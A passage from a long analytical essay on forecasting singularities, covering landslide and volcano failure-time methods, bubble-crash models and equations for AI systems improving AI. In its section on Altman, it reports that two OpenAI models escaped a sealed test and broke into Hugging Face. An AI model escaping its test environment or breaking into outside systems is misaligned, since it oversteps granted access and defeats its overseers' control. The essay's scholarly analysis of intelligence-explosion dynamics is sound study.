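Old trends have failed as forecasts before. At Hanson's rate for the farming era, world output would have grown by 17% between 1820 and 2019, but in Roodman's figures it grew about a hundredfold. Prediction recovered once industry had spread and its growth became a new trend, and economists now forecast next year's output fairly well. Vinge's claim requires a lasting failure, which he expects because the minds in charge would remain beyond ours.

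Researchers could test for a real horizon by comparing five-year forecasts that ended before greater minds appeared with five-year forecasts that began before that event and ended after it. Because all the forecasts covered the same length of time, distance alone could not explain a difference in accuracy. Vinge's claim would gain strong support if, on many unrelated subjects, the forecasts that crossed the event did no better than guesses made without knowledge of past trends, and if new forecasts remained just as poor for years afterwards. If only forecasts about wages and computer chips failed, that would be an ordinary regime change. Bostrom and Hanson would expect forecasts based on physical limits and competition to remain accurate.

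Nobody can run this test until the event has happened, and the researchers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as the event.

### Altman's claim to be in the singularity

A remark by Sam Altman shows why that agreement matters. On 25 July 2026, he said on the podcast *Relentless* that "we" are now in the singularity. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Altman added that he expected the singularity to be "hugely positive". If he meant an event horizon in the strong sense, he could not know whether it would be positive.

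Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that a singularity, in the precise sense they take from Vinge, requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly. They argue that today's systems do neither. A model's internal settings stop changing when training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. A better model requires another training run, which people start.

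Vinge's text is less precise than they suggest. In one place he calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and in another he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway". He does not require any single machine to rewrite itself, and he allows for greater minds that are not machines. If AI systems did all the work of designing and training their successors, most people would call that self-improvement, even though each model stayed fixed after training.

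Riemer and Peter also say that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. If that were right, Altman's claim would be meaningless rather than false. But a 1965 definition by the statistician I. J. Good, which Vinge quotes, doesn't need a single scale. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, so it has to be ahead on every scale. By that definition, Altman was wrong in July 2026 if Riemer and Peter are right that current systems are hopeless at some tasks any child can do.

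Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, used a looser criterion. He observed that no one person is said to understand a whole Boeing 747, and concluded that large companies already had superhuman abilities and that the singularity had either happened or was under way.

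## Market crashes, landslides and eruptions

A slope often creeps faster and faster before it collapses. Engineers who monitor unstable slopes deliberately fit the movement with a curve whose speed becomes infinite on a date, t*, and use that date to estimate when the slope will fall. Some volcanologists do the same with swelling ground and small earthquakes, and a group of physicists has tried it with share prices. They all treat t* as the end of the process they are measuring and don't expect the speed or price to become infinite.

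### A straight line that ends in a landslide

On many slopes, the rate at which the ground speeds up depends on how fast it is already moving. In 1988 the American geologist Barry Voight described this with the equation

dv/dt = av^(1+e)

where v is the speed and a and e are constants. It is the hyperbolic equation again, with speed in place of population. When e = 1, the solution is v = C/(t* - t), where C is a constant, so 1 divided by the speed falls in a straight line to zero at t*, like 1 divided by the population in Yakovenko's plot. An engineer can lay a ruler along the points and read off the date. This is the inverse-velocity method, which the Japanese researcher Fukuzono had introduced a few years before Voight's paper.

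Suppose a slope creeps at 10 mm a day and, five days later, at 20 mm a day. One divided by the speed has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. At that pace it will reach zero in another five days, when the slope is estimated to fail.

The impossible speed at the end matters much less here than an infinite population does. In this example C is 100 mm, so the formula gives a speed of one metre a day 2.4 hours before t*, and walking pace less than a tenth of a second before. The rock must break loose and stop following the equation at some point, but if the equation holds until the last day, the forecast is wrong by a day at most, whereas world population left its curve more than thirty years before the predicted date.

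The acceleration also has a plausible physical cause. *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides* treats the slope as a block on an incline, with friction that can weaken as the block moves faster. When it does, each gain in speed reduces the friction, which lets the block speed up further. In this regime, e = 1 follows from the physics, whereas Voight had to choose that value to match the data. According to *Spring-block friction model for landslides* (2024), the whole failure can last from days to decades.

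### Vaiont and Bingham Canyon

In October 1963, a mountainside in northern Italy slid into the Vaiont reservoir, and the resulting wave killed about 2,000 people. Surveyors had been measuring the slope's movement. In *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides*, the inverse speeds of all the survey markers fall in roughly straight lines, and Voight concluded from such a plot that a warning would have been possible more than ten days ahead. *Towards Landslide Predictions*, by Sornette, Helmstetter and colleagues, used the friction model to obtain good failure dates from data ending up to 20 days before the collapse. All of these analyses were done after the slope had fallen, by researchers who knew the date.

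Staff at the Bingham Canyon copper mine in Utah successfully predicted when a slope would fail. They noticed the movement around the start of 2013, and on 10 April about 145 million tonnes of rock and mine waste slid into the mine, in two stages about an hour and a half apart. Nobody was hurt. Williams, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of historic InSAR monitoring data prior to the Manefay Slide*, call it arguably the largest slope failure ever inside a mine. Brad Ross, who led a planning team there, says the failure was predicted two months ahead, according to the American Geophysical Union's landslide blog (AGU, 2017). On the day, the operators cleared the area and announced that failure was imminent, and the first slide came about seven hours later.

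Williams and colleagues credit the accurate timing to several independent instruments that staff could check against one another, including radar, wire gauges and reflecting prisms that a robotic surveying station measured. Bingham Canyon is therefore good evidence that acceleration can provide a usable warning, whichever formula the mine used to turn it into a date. Ross and several employees of the mine or its owner co-wrote the paper, so this is an insider account, but it is hard to dispute that the collapse caused no casualties.

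The mine's staff did much worse at predicting what would happen next. An equation for creep can't be used to calculate how far the rubble will travel, and the staff underestimated both that distance and the amount of rock. They also misunderstood how the slope would break. Because of these errors, the slide destroyed a good deal of heavy equipment.

### Slopes that speed up and then slow down

Williams and colleagues later analysed satellite radar images of the mine and found that the ground had been moving since 2008. The movement slowed between 2009 and 2010, then accelerated through 2011. On an inverse-velocity plot, the slowdown would have turned the line away from zero three years before the collapse.

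Other slopes accelerate but never collapse. La Clapière, in the French Alps, sped up to a peak in the 1980s and then slowed. When Sornette and colleagues fitted the friction model to it, they found stable sliding, in which friction eventually ends the acceleration. The sliding at Vaiont was unstable. Extrapolating from the acceleration alone would have given a failure date for both slopes.

The Veslemannen slope in Norway repeatedly sped up and slowed down before it fell. Lei and Sornette (2026), in *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, write that this behaviour broke the assumptions of the usual methods and led to frequent false alarms. An alarm set to go off at a fixed speed doesn't require an estimate of t*. Lei and Sornette contrast Veslemannen with Preonzo, in Switzerland, where such an alarm led to a timely evacuation before the slope collapsed on 15 May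 2012.

An inverse-velocity forecast at Preonzo could have gone badly wrong, because the slope did not follow e = 1. *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements* (2024) fits its speed with two curves, with e of about 0.53 in the early stage and about 2.04 in the final stage. A straight line drawn along the latest points of such a curve gives a remaining time equal to e times the true one. The forecast would therefore have been about half the true remaining time early on and about twice the true remaining time in the final stage, which is the more dangerous error. According to the same paper, the ground at Mount St Helens also followed two curves in turn before an eruption.

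### How the error shrinks

Forecasts usually improve as failure approaches. If each speed measured on the earlier slope, 10 and then 20 mm a day, could be wrong by 1 mm a day, the estimated time left is anywhere from 3.8 to 6.9 days. Two and a half days later the slope is moving at 40 mm a day, and the latest two readings put the collapse 2.2 to 2.9 days away. The time left has halved, but the uncertainty has fallen to about a quarter, because the same measurement error matters less when the ground moves faster. Lei and Sornette likewise find that their forecasts become much more precise during the final acceleration. A date accurate to within a day is very useful to a village that needs an hour to evacuate, but it comes too late for anyone who wants to reinforce the slope.

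The usual way of drawing the line can waste this advantage. Volcanologists often count small earthquakes instead of measuring speed, and plot 1 divided by the daily count. *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018) describes how Voight fitted the line by least squares, which in its ordinary form gives every point equal weight, even though the points from quiet days are much less reliable. If earthquakes come at random and average 4 a day, a typical day has between 2 and 6, and 1 divided by the count ranges from 0.17 to 0.5. At an average of 100 a day, it stays between 0.009 and 0.011. The quiet early days are therefore more than a hundred times as noisy on the plot as the busy late ones. Days with no earthquakes can't be plotted, because 1 divided by zero is undefined.

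Andrew Bell and colleagues suggested in 2011 that volcanologists should instead fit the counts directly, using the Poisson distribution, which describes random counts. Another group later found that a bell curve matched its own data better, so the right correction evidently varies between volcanoes. Earthquakes are less useful for forecasting landslides, because few landslides are known to follow an accelerating series of earthquakes, as Bell notes in *Predictability of Landslide Timing From Quasi‐Periodic Precursory Earthquakes* (2018).

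### Adding waves to the curve

Qinghua Lei, an engineering geologist, and Didier Sornette, the physicist who wrote the 2001 paper on population with Johansen, think the repeated slowdowns contain useful information. Their formula is the log-periodic power law, which Sornette and Charles Sammis proposed for earthquakes in 1995:

y = A + (t* - t)^m {B + C cos[ω ln(t* - t) - φ]}

Here y is the measured quantity, such as how far a slope has moved, and A, B, C, m, ω and φ are constants. Without the cosine, the formula is a power law. If m lies between 0 and 1, y approaches the finite value A at t*, but its rate of change becomes infinite. The cosine adds waves that shorten as t* approaches, each lasting a fixed fraction as long as the one before.

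These waves can help to locate t*. Suppose each wave lasts half as long as the previous one, with crests on days 0, 200 and 300. The remaining gaps will be 50 days, 25 days and so on, adding up to 100, so t* is day 400. Doubling times that keep halving add up in the same way. A forecaster can use both the general acceleration and the shortening waves to estimate t*.

The disadvantage of this formula is that it is so flexible that it will often fit waves to noise. It has seven adjustable numbers, including t*, while the plain power law has four. In their 2026 study, Lei and Sornette accept values of ω from 3 to 15, so each wave may last from 12% to 66% as long as the one before.

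In *Log‐Periodic Power Law Singularities in Landslide Dynamics* (2025), Lei and Sornette tested whether the waves are real, using data from 52 landslides. Some of their tests assume the formula and some do not, and they concluded that the waves are statistically significant. They suggest that a slope moves in bursts as friction along its cracks drops suddenly, while the bridges of solid rock between the cracks slowly corrode.

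They then compared the formula with the plain power law on 109 landslides, rockbursts in mines, glacier collapses and eruptions from the past century. According to their summary, LPPLS, the version with waves, did significantly better on a range of measures. The fits were made in hindsight, and they leave forecasting to future work. All 109 events were catastrophes, with no slopes like La Clapière among them, so the sample can show how well a curve describes the approach to collapse but not how often the same curve appears and no collapse follows.

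The 2026 study comes closer to forecasting. Lei and Sornette stepped through the records of Preonzo, Veslemannen and a Norwegian rockfall called Stampa, using at each point only the measurements available by then. Their warning scheme combines the formula with two other signs, a growing share of fast days and speeds too extreme to belong with the rest. The share of fast days usually grew first, and the extreme speeds appeared shortly before failure.

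Lei and Sornette don't let t* trigger a warning by itself, because the fit is too sensitive to noise and to the details of the procedure. When the fitted m is above 1, they conclude that the data show no approaching singularity and interpret t* only as a prediction horizon. These precautions are sensible, but they designed the scheme after all three slopes had collapsed, so the test is weaker than one on slopes whose outcome was still unknown.

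### Twelve sealed forecasts of an eruption

Such a test is now under way at Axial Seamount, an undersea volcano about 500 km off the coast of Oregon that erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. Magma collecting beneath it lifts the seafloor, which drops by two or three metres when the volcano erupts. Researchers used this repeating pattern to forecast the 2015 eruption about seven months ahead, with a one-year window. Later forecasts by the same method have been unreliable because the seafloor does not rise at a steady rate. Newsbeast's *Το γιγαντιαίο υποθαλάσσιο ηφαίστειο που είναι ενεργό και αναμένεται να εκραγεί* reported in January 2026 that an eruption expected by the end of 2025 had not happened, and that scientists now expected it in mid to late 2026.

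In November 2025, Lei, Sornette and colleagues began registering forecasts from the log-periodic formula (*Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, 2025). They write each forecast in a document that they will keep secret until after the next eruption, and publish a digital fingerprint of the file. If they changed a single character, the fingerprint would no longer match. They had sealed twelve forecasts by 10 November 2026.

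This prevents the group from rewriting a forecast or quietly dropping a bad one, but it leaves two problems. Lei and colleagues say they will develop the statistical criteria for success once the documents are public, when they will already know the result. They should have fixed the criteria first. Also, twelve forecasts of one eruption are not independent tests, because they share most of their data.

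### Traders who copy one another

The argument for financial markets, which Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Sornette set out in 2000, starts from imitation among traders. Purchases and sales largely cancel out when traders decide independently, but when they copy one another, one trader's decision to sell can spread to many others. As the copying gets stronger, the market approaches a critical point at which so many traders may sell together that the price collapses.

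Traders who know that a crash is becoming more likely will keep their shares only if the price rises fast enough to make up for the risk. Suppose a crash would cut the price by 20%. If the chance of a crash tomorrow is 1%, the price must rise about 0.2% if there isn't one. If the chance is 5%, the price must rise about 1%. The price therefore rises faster as a crash becomes more likely. In this model, t* is the most likely date for a crash, but a boom can also end without one.

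It is a clever explanation of why sensible people might keep buying before a crash. But nobody measures the strength of imitation directly, just as nobody measured von Foerster's human coalitions, so most of the evidence comes from the shape of the price curve. Johansen and Sornette list crashes that fit, including Wall Street in 1929 and 1987 and the Nasdaq in 2000, along with 21 bubbles in Latin America and Asia.

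They also report that many different sets of constants fit almost equally well, and they consider a reliable fit of their most elaborate formula "quite impossible" with only a few hundred noisy data points. To choose among the candidates, they keep those whose constants resemble those from earlier crashes. This is a reasonable way to reject absurd fits, but because it also discards fits that look different, the similarity between crashes is poor evidence for the theory.

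The economist James Feigenbaum tested the waves in American share prices before the crash of October 1987. He could not reject them using all the data up to the crash, but he could when he left out the last year. Sornette and Johansen replied, in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, that it is naive to study a critical point after removing the data closest to it. They are right if the aim is to describe a crash, but a forecaster in October 1986 would have had only the data that Feigenbaum kept.

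### A common date of 2052

In the 2001 paper, Johansen and Sornette applied the same methods to human history. They used world population and DeLong's estimates of world output since the year 0, American share prices since 1790 and several other share indices. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

Their individual results agree less closely. With a plain power law, t* came to 2078 for population, and to 2068 and 2067 for two American share indexes, the Dow Jones and the S&P. After they added waves, the best fit for population gave 2056 and a second gave 2079. An extended version of the formula gave 2053 for the Dow. World output gave no date of its own. They plotted it with t* fixed at 2040, 2050 and 2060, and found all three satisfactory.

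The range of ten years comes from refitting the curve to eight versions of the population data, made by removing a few points from the beginning or end or by adding the latest estimate. Seven gave dates close to 2052, but the version that ended in 1970 did not, so somebody using the method in that year would have forecast a different date. In the population fits, each wave lasts a little over a third as long as the one before, so there are only about three and a half waves between the year 0 and 1998. That is very little evidence for a formula with seven adjustable numbers, especially as the old population figures are statistical reconstructions.

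In a note added before publication, Johansen and Sornette cite further support from Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou. The three had fitted a similar law to 14 economic crises, from the Neolithic to 1975, and obtained a date of 2080, give or take 30 years. But that date depends on a historian's list of crises, so it has the same weakness as the dates from lists of milestones.

Johansen and Sornette interpret 2052 as an abrupt transition to a new kind of society. They knew that population growth had already peaked, in 1970 by their estimate, and explained the early slowdown by comparing it to a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, it rattles faster and faster, and in theory it would turn infinitely many times in a finite time, but friction stops it first. They argue that the limits of a finite world round off the singularity in the same way, and that humanity may already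 have entered the transition.

The comparison is fair as physics, but it makes the forecast very hard to refute. The slowdown came about 80 years before t*, which they describe as only 4% of the period studied, the same percentage that von Foerster and colleagues had used to make their own extrapolation look short. But 80 years is a human lifetime, and the coin departs from its ideal motion only in the last instant. They also list a severe recession, a society in balance with nature and the colonisation of other planets as possible futures. If any of these would count as the new regime, the forecast contains little beyond the date.

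The fit to the Dow put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, although Johansen and Sornette advised taking such extrapolations with a "hand-full of salt". The Dow ended 2020 a little above 30,000 and did not close above 40,000 until May 2024. Share prices did rise a great deal, as they had forecast, but more slowly than the accelerating curve implied.

### Crash forecasts registered in advance

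Sornette's group at ETH Zurich used sealed forecasts for markets long before the volcano experiment. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) set out to test whether researchers can recognise a bubble before it ends and forecast its end better than chance. The group registered three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and a fourth that December. The second volume (2010) covered seven bubbles and gave likely end dates for four. The third (2010) covered 27 and gave dates for 25.

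The fingerprints prove when the group made its forecasts, and its promise to publish every failure answers the complaint that people who predict crashes boast only of their successes. But judging the forecasts also requires knowing how often they would come true by luck, which the group wrote in 2009 "remains to be quantified". Suppose assets that have risen very fast lose a tenth of their value at some point in half of all six-month periods. Someone who names a six-month window for each of 27 such assets, and counts any fall of that size as a success, should then be right 13 or 14 times without using a formula. Markets also tend to fall together, so one bad month can make a dozen forecasts come true at once.

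The group targeted bubbles that might end within about six months. It did not specifically target the largest and rarest, because collecting enough of them for a reliable conclusion would take too long "in relation to, say, an academic career".

### Why slopes are easier to forecast than markets

Lei and Sornette collected 52 landslides for one study, and engineers can watch many more slopes. The slopes differ, but cracking and friction act in all of them, and researchers can study both in a laboratory. For volcanoes the mechanism is less certain, since *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* finds it unclear how rock failure would explain the accelerating earthquakes. Even so, volcanologists know magma is collecting under Axial Seamount because they can measure the seafloor rising. In a market, the supposed cause is traders imitating one another, and how much they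 do so can change with the rules, the technology or the news.

Market prices arrive every second, but they reflect company profits, interest rates and everything else traders care about, as well as any tendency of traders to copy each other. Radar measures the movement of the rock itself, and can keep measuring it until the rock falls. The most informative readings come at the end, when an inverse-velocity forecast is also most accurate.

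Landslide forecasts are also much easier to judge than market forecasts. The wall at Bingham Canyon had clearly collapsed, and seismometers recorded the time. A crash has no such natural definition, so if a bubble ends quietly, the forecast could count as either a success or a failure. A market forecast can also change the result if traders believe it and sell, whereas evacuating a village has no effect on the mountain above it.

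## Equations for AI that improves AI

An unstable slope can speed up because its own movement weakens the friction that holds it back. Many AI researchers expect a similar loop in their field, in which better AI systems do more of the work of building the next ones. Whether an equation for this loop has a critical time depends on how much each system improves on the last and, above all, on how long each improvement takes.

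I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so his ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and he concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But his premises don't specify how much better each machine would be. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the machines keep getting better forever, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if the loop depends on something AI can't supply.

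Good also gave no timetable. Solomonoff did in 1985, with the doublings that reach infinity after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the machines don't have to double in speed each time to reach infinity in a finite time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first needs two years to design its successor, the next three need 6 months, 2.7 months and 1.5 months. Infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the first four design times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. These also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have passed. A million generations take about 29 years.

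### When AI systems do the research

Economists usually start from a version of the equation that Jones proposed for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1-β)

In the AI version, A is efficiency, or how much research work a given amount of computing power yields. L is research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β = 0.5 and A quadruples, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before.

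With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows as A rises, and there is no t*. Now let AI systems do all the research. Their labour is L = CA, where C is the computing power they run on. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ - β

where k equals δC^λ and stays constant as long as C does. This is the hyperbolic equation with e = λ - β. AI labour plays the part that Kremer gave to a growing population of inventors.

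A reaches infinity at a finite date, t*, if r is above 1, meaning that λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling, so the next doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole infinite series takes 7.7 years. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so growth slows and there is no t*.

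A rise in A means more or faster workers, but not cleverer ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord therefore calls this a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on their own intelligence. Nobody has yet modelled that convincingly, partly because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence.

### Ord's blow-up condition

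Ord's paper, published in August 2026, asks how far the critical time depends on choosing a power of A. He replaces kA^r with any function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb from A0, the starting level, gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If the integral of 1/f(A) from A0 to infinity is finite, A reaches infinity after that much time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and also requires f to stay above zero so that A never stalls. The integral is 1/A0 for f(A) = A², but infinite for f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth.

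His counterexample is f(A) = A log A, which gives the double-exponential curve that Kurzweil preferred. Its integral is infinite too. On this curve, A takes equally long to go from 10 to 100, from 100 to 10,000 and from 10,000 to 100 million. Each stage squares A, and reaching infinity would take infinitely many stages of equal length, so A never gets there. If f(A) is A(log A)² instead, each squaring takes half as long as the last, so the total time is finite and there is a singularity.

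If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would still be finite on every date. Ord thinks A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. He admits that this is a narrow case, which a small amount of duplicated effort would spoil.

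### No infinity from loops of fixed length

His more important argument concerns time. All these equations let a gain in A speed up research at once, but a real AI system has to exist before it can help to build the next one. Ord therefore counts turns of the loop:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If every turn takes the same time, A can't reach infinity on any date, however large the gains, because only finitely many turns happen before that date and each adds a finite amount. Roodman's small economy, which advanced one generation at a time, is an example with f(A) = A². Starting from the same value of 1, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one unit of time, while the step-by-step version has only doubled by then.

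The same is true if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum. For a singularity, it has to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period.
2. The gains in A add up to more than any finite amount.

A loop that fails one condition can't make up for it by doing better on the other. If the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, the gains soon become too large to write down, but there is no singularity because the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... have no finite total. If the nth turn instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the first million turns take more than 13 years and raise A by only about 14. Yet all the infinitely many turns fit into 101 years, and A passes every finite level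 in that time.

Doubling times can be misleading here. Suppose each turn of a loop takes a year, and successive turns multiply A by 2, 4 and 16. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six to three, and it will keep falling towards zero if the pattern continues. But A stays finite, because each turn still takes a year. For this reason, Ord suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

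### Solomonoff's loop with a three-month minimum

Solomonoff's example shows what a minimum does. Keep his doublings of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, but let no turn take less than 3 months. Here is the speed of the machines, as a multiple of the starting speed:

| Years from the start | No minimum | Minimum of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
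| 3.875 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | no meaning | 512 |
| 6 | no meaning | 8,192 |

At year 4, when Solomonoff's machines would be infinitely fast, these machines have doubled in speed five times and are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then grows exponentially, doubling four times a year, and passes a million times the starting speed before year 8.

A minimum generation time is very plausible. Ord's examples of feedback loops take seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a better training method, and decades for a new way of making chips. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training run can now take three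 months or more. Companies can avoid some of that wait by improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but nobody knows the limits of either method.

Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the default for a loop that takes time. His classification is right, but once the generation time has reached its minimum, that default holds only if the percentage gain per turn keeps rising. If each turn adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential, as in the table. Ord finds that case plausible. He describes an explosion in which growth accelerates as machines take over from people, then continues at a much faster but steady rate, and finally levels off as the systems approach some limit.

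The two loops in the table are identical until about six weeks before t*, so nobody could have told them apart from earlier results. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, the blow-up condition depends on f at every level of A, but researchers can measure f only over the levels reached so far. Returns could later weaken or strengthen, so measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity unless researchers assume a particular form for f. The measurements are still evidence about whether progress will accelerate over the next few steps, which is usually what a forecaster needs to know first.

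### Estimates of the research return

Researchers who estimate the feedback usually report the ratio λ/β, or research return, which they confusingly also call r. This ratio and Ord's exponent both pass 1 when λ equals β, but the ratio is easier to measure. If research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, it is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI systems took over all the research, the return stayed in this range and nothing else held them up, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues say the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

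*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gets a lower figure from a more detailed model. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this absurd, and separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (the work it does per unit of computing on those tasks). Both have to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

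He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, an explosion follows in 49% of the draws. It never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so they are too rough to determine whether an explosion would follow.

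In the simple equation, t* exists only if the return is above 1, and even then the date is very sensitive to the return. Suppose that AI systems take over all research when efficiency is tripling every year, and that they duplicate no effort. Then t* is 1.9 years away if the return is 1.9, 5.5 years away if it is 1.2, and about 14 years away if it is 1.07.

Tadepalli treats accelerating growth and a true singularity as the same outcome, because in his equations they require the same conditions. But if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to produce, growth can accelerate without reaching infinity on a finite date. His 49% is therefore better read as the chance of a sustained acceleration if his model is right. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

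### How strong the loop is now

Those estimates describe what would happen if AI did the research, or as it takes over more of it. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop already is. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and trace the effect of a gain in capability once around the loop.

In past data, tripling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the index by about seven points. The group assumes a research return of 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. So for the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point rise must at least triple research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

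The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best scores rose by 16 points, and the company's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That comes to a compounded gain of 9% per point. The group thinks the engineers probably overestimated the effect, and concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

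This conclusion is reasonable but not very secure. One estimate the group lists is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. With that figure, the research return is 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7% per point, so the engineers' fourfold gain would be enough. But technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain works out to 4% per point, which is too little on either estimate.

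An acceleration might also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some of the work. If two processes each use half of a system's computing power, and AI cuts the computing power one of them needs to almost nothing, the whole system becomes at most twice as efficient. After that, progress depends on the other process. Some improvements also soon reach a limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient.

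Computing power for experiments could be the most serious bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether an explosion happens depends on whether more research labour can make up for fewer experiments. If it can do so easily, an explosion still requires λ to be greater than β. If it can't, an explosion requires β to be below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. But then human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Attempts to measure how well labour replaces experiments have been inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say that the available data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must.

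### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis's growth assumptions. Riley Harris's summary of the paper describes the hypothesis as the claim that each round of self-improvement leaves the system better equipped for the next. Thorstad objects that each round is also harder than the last, because good ideas become scarcer, the slowest part of the process holds back the rest, and physical limits get closer. He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance.

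These objections refute Good's "unquestionably", but they don't show that an explosion is unlikely, because the equations already include the growing difficulty of ideas as β. In most fields, keeping up the same pace of progress has taken ever more researchers, and the number of human researchers grows slowly. Chan and colleagues reply that if AI did all the research, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. They say the same expansion took seventy years for human researchers in the United States. Whether that is enough for an explosion depends on the research return, and the estimates fall on both sides of 1.

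The argument about linear improvement is weaker than it looks. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady pace, but the rating is a logarithm of playing strength. Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially if one measures the odds of their beating a fixed opponent. Taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it can't remove a singularity, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. (Other changes of measure can create or remove an infinity.)

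Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. The equation with r assumes that AI systems do all the research and never wait for anything. In August 2026, by Anthropic's count, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The people, experiments and training runs still in the loop could limit it well before physics does.

### Fast growth without a singularity

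In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, stressing the word "probably". But he warns that the process would not be safe just because there was no singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and then never accelerated it again, the curve would keep its old shape, but people would have to deal with a decade's progress every year.

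Safety research, laws and public debate might not speed up nearly as much. The gap between competitors would widen too. A company three months behind the leader would be behind by as much progress as used to take two and a half years.

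## Fitting a singularity to measurements of AI, 2025 to 2026

Nobody can measure the feedback in AI research beyond AI's current level, so the equations for self-improvement don't give a date. Since 2025, several forecasters have instead fitted curves directly to measurements of AI. Most used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

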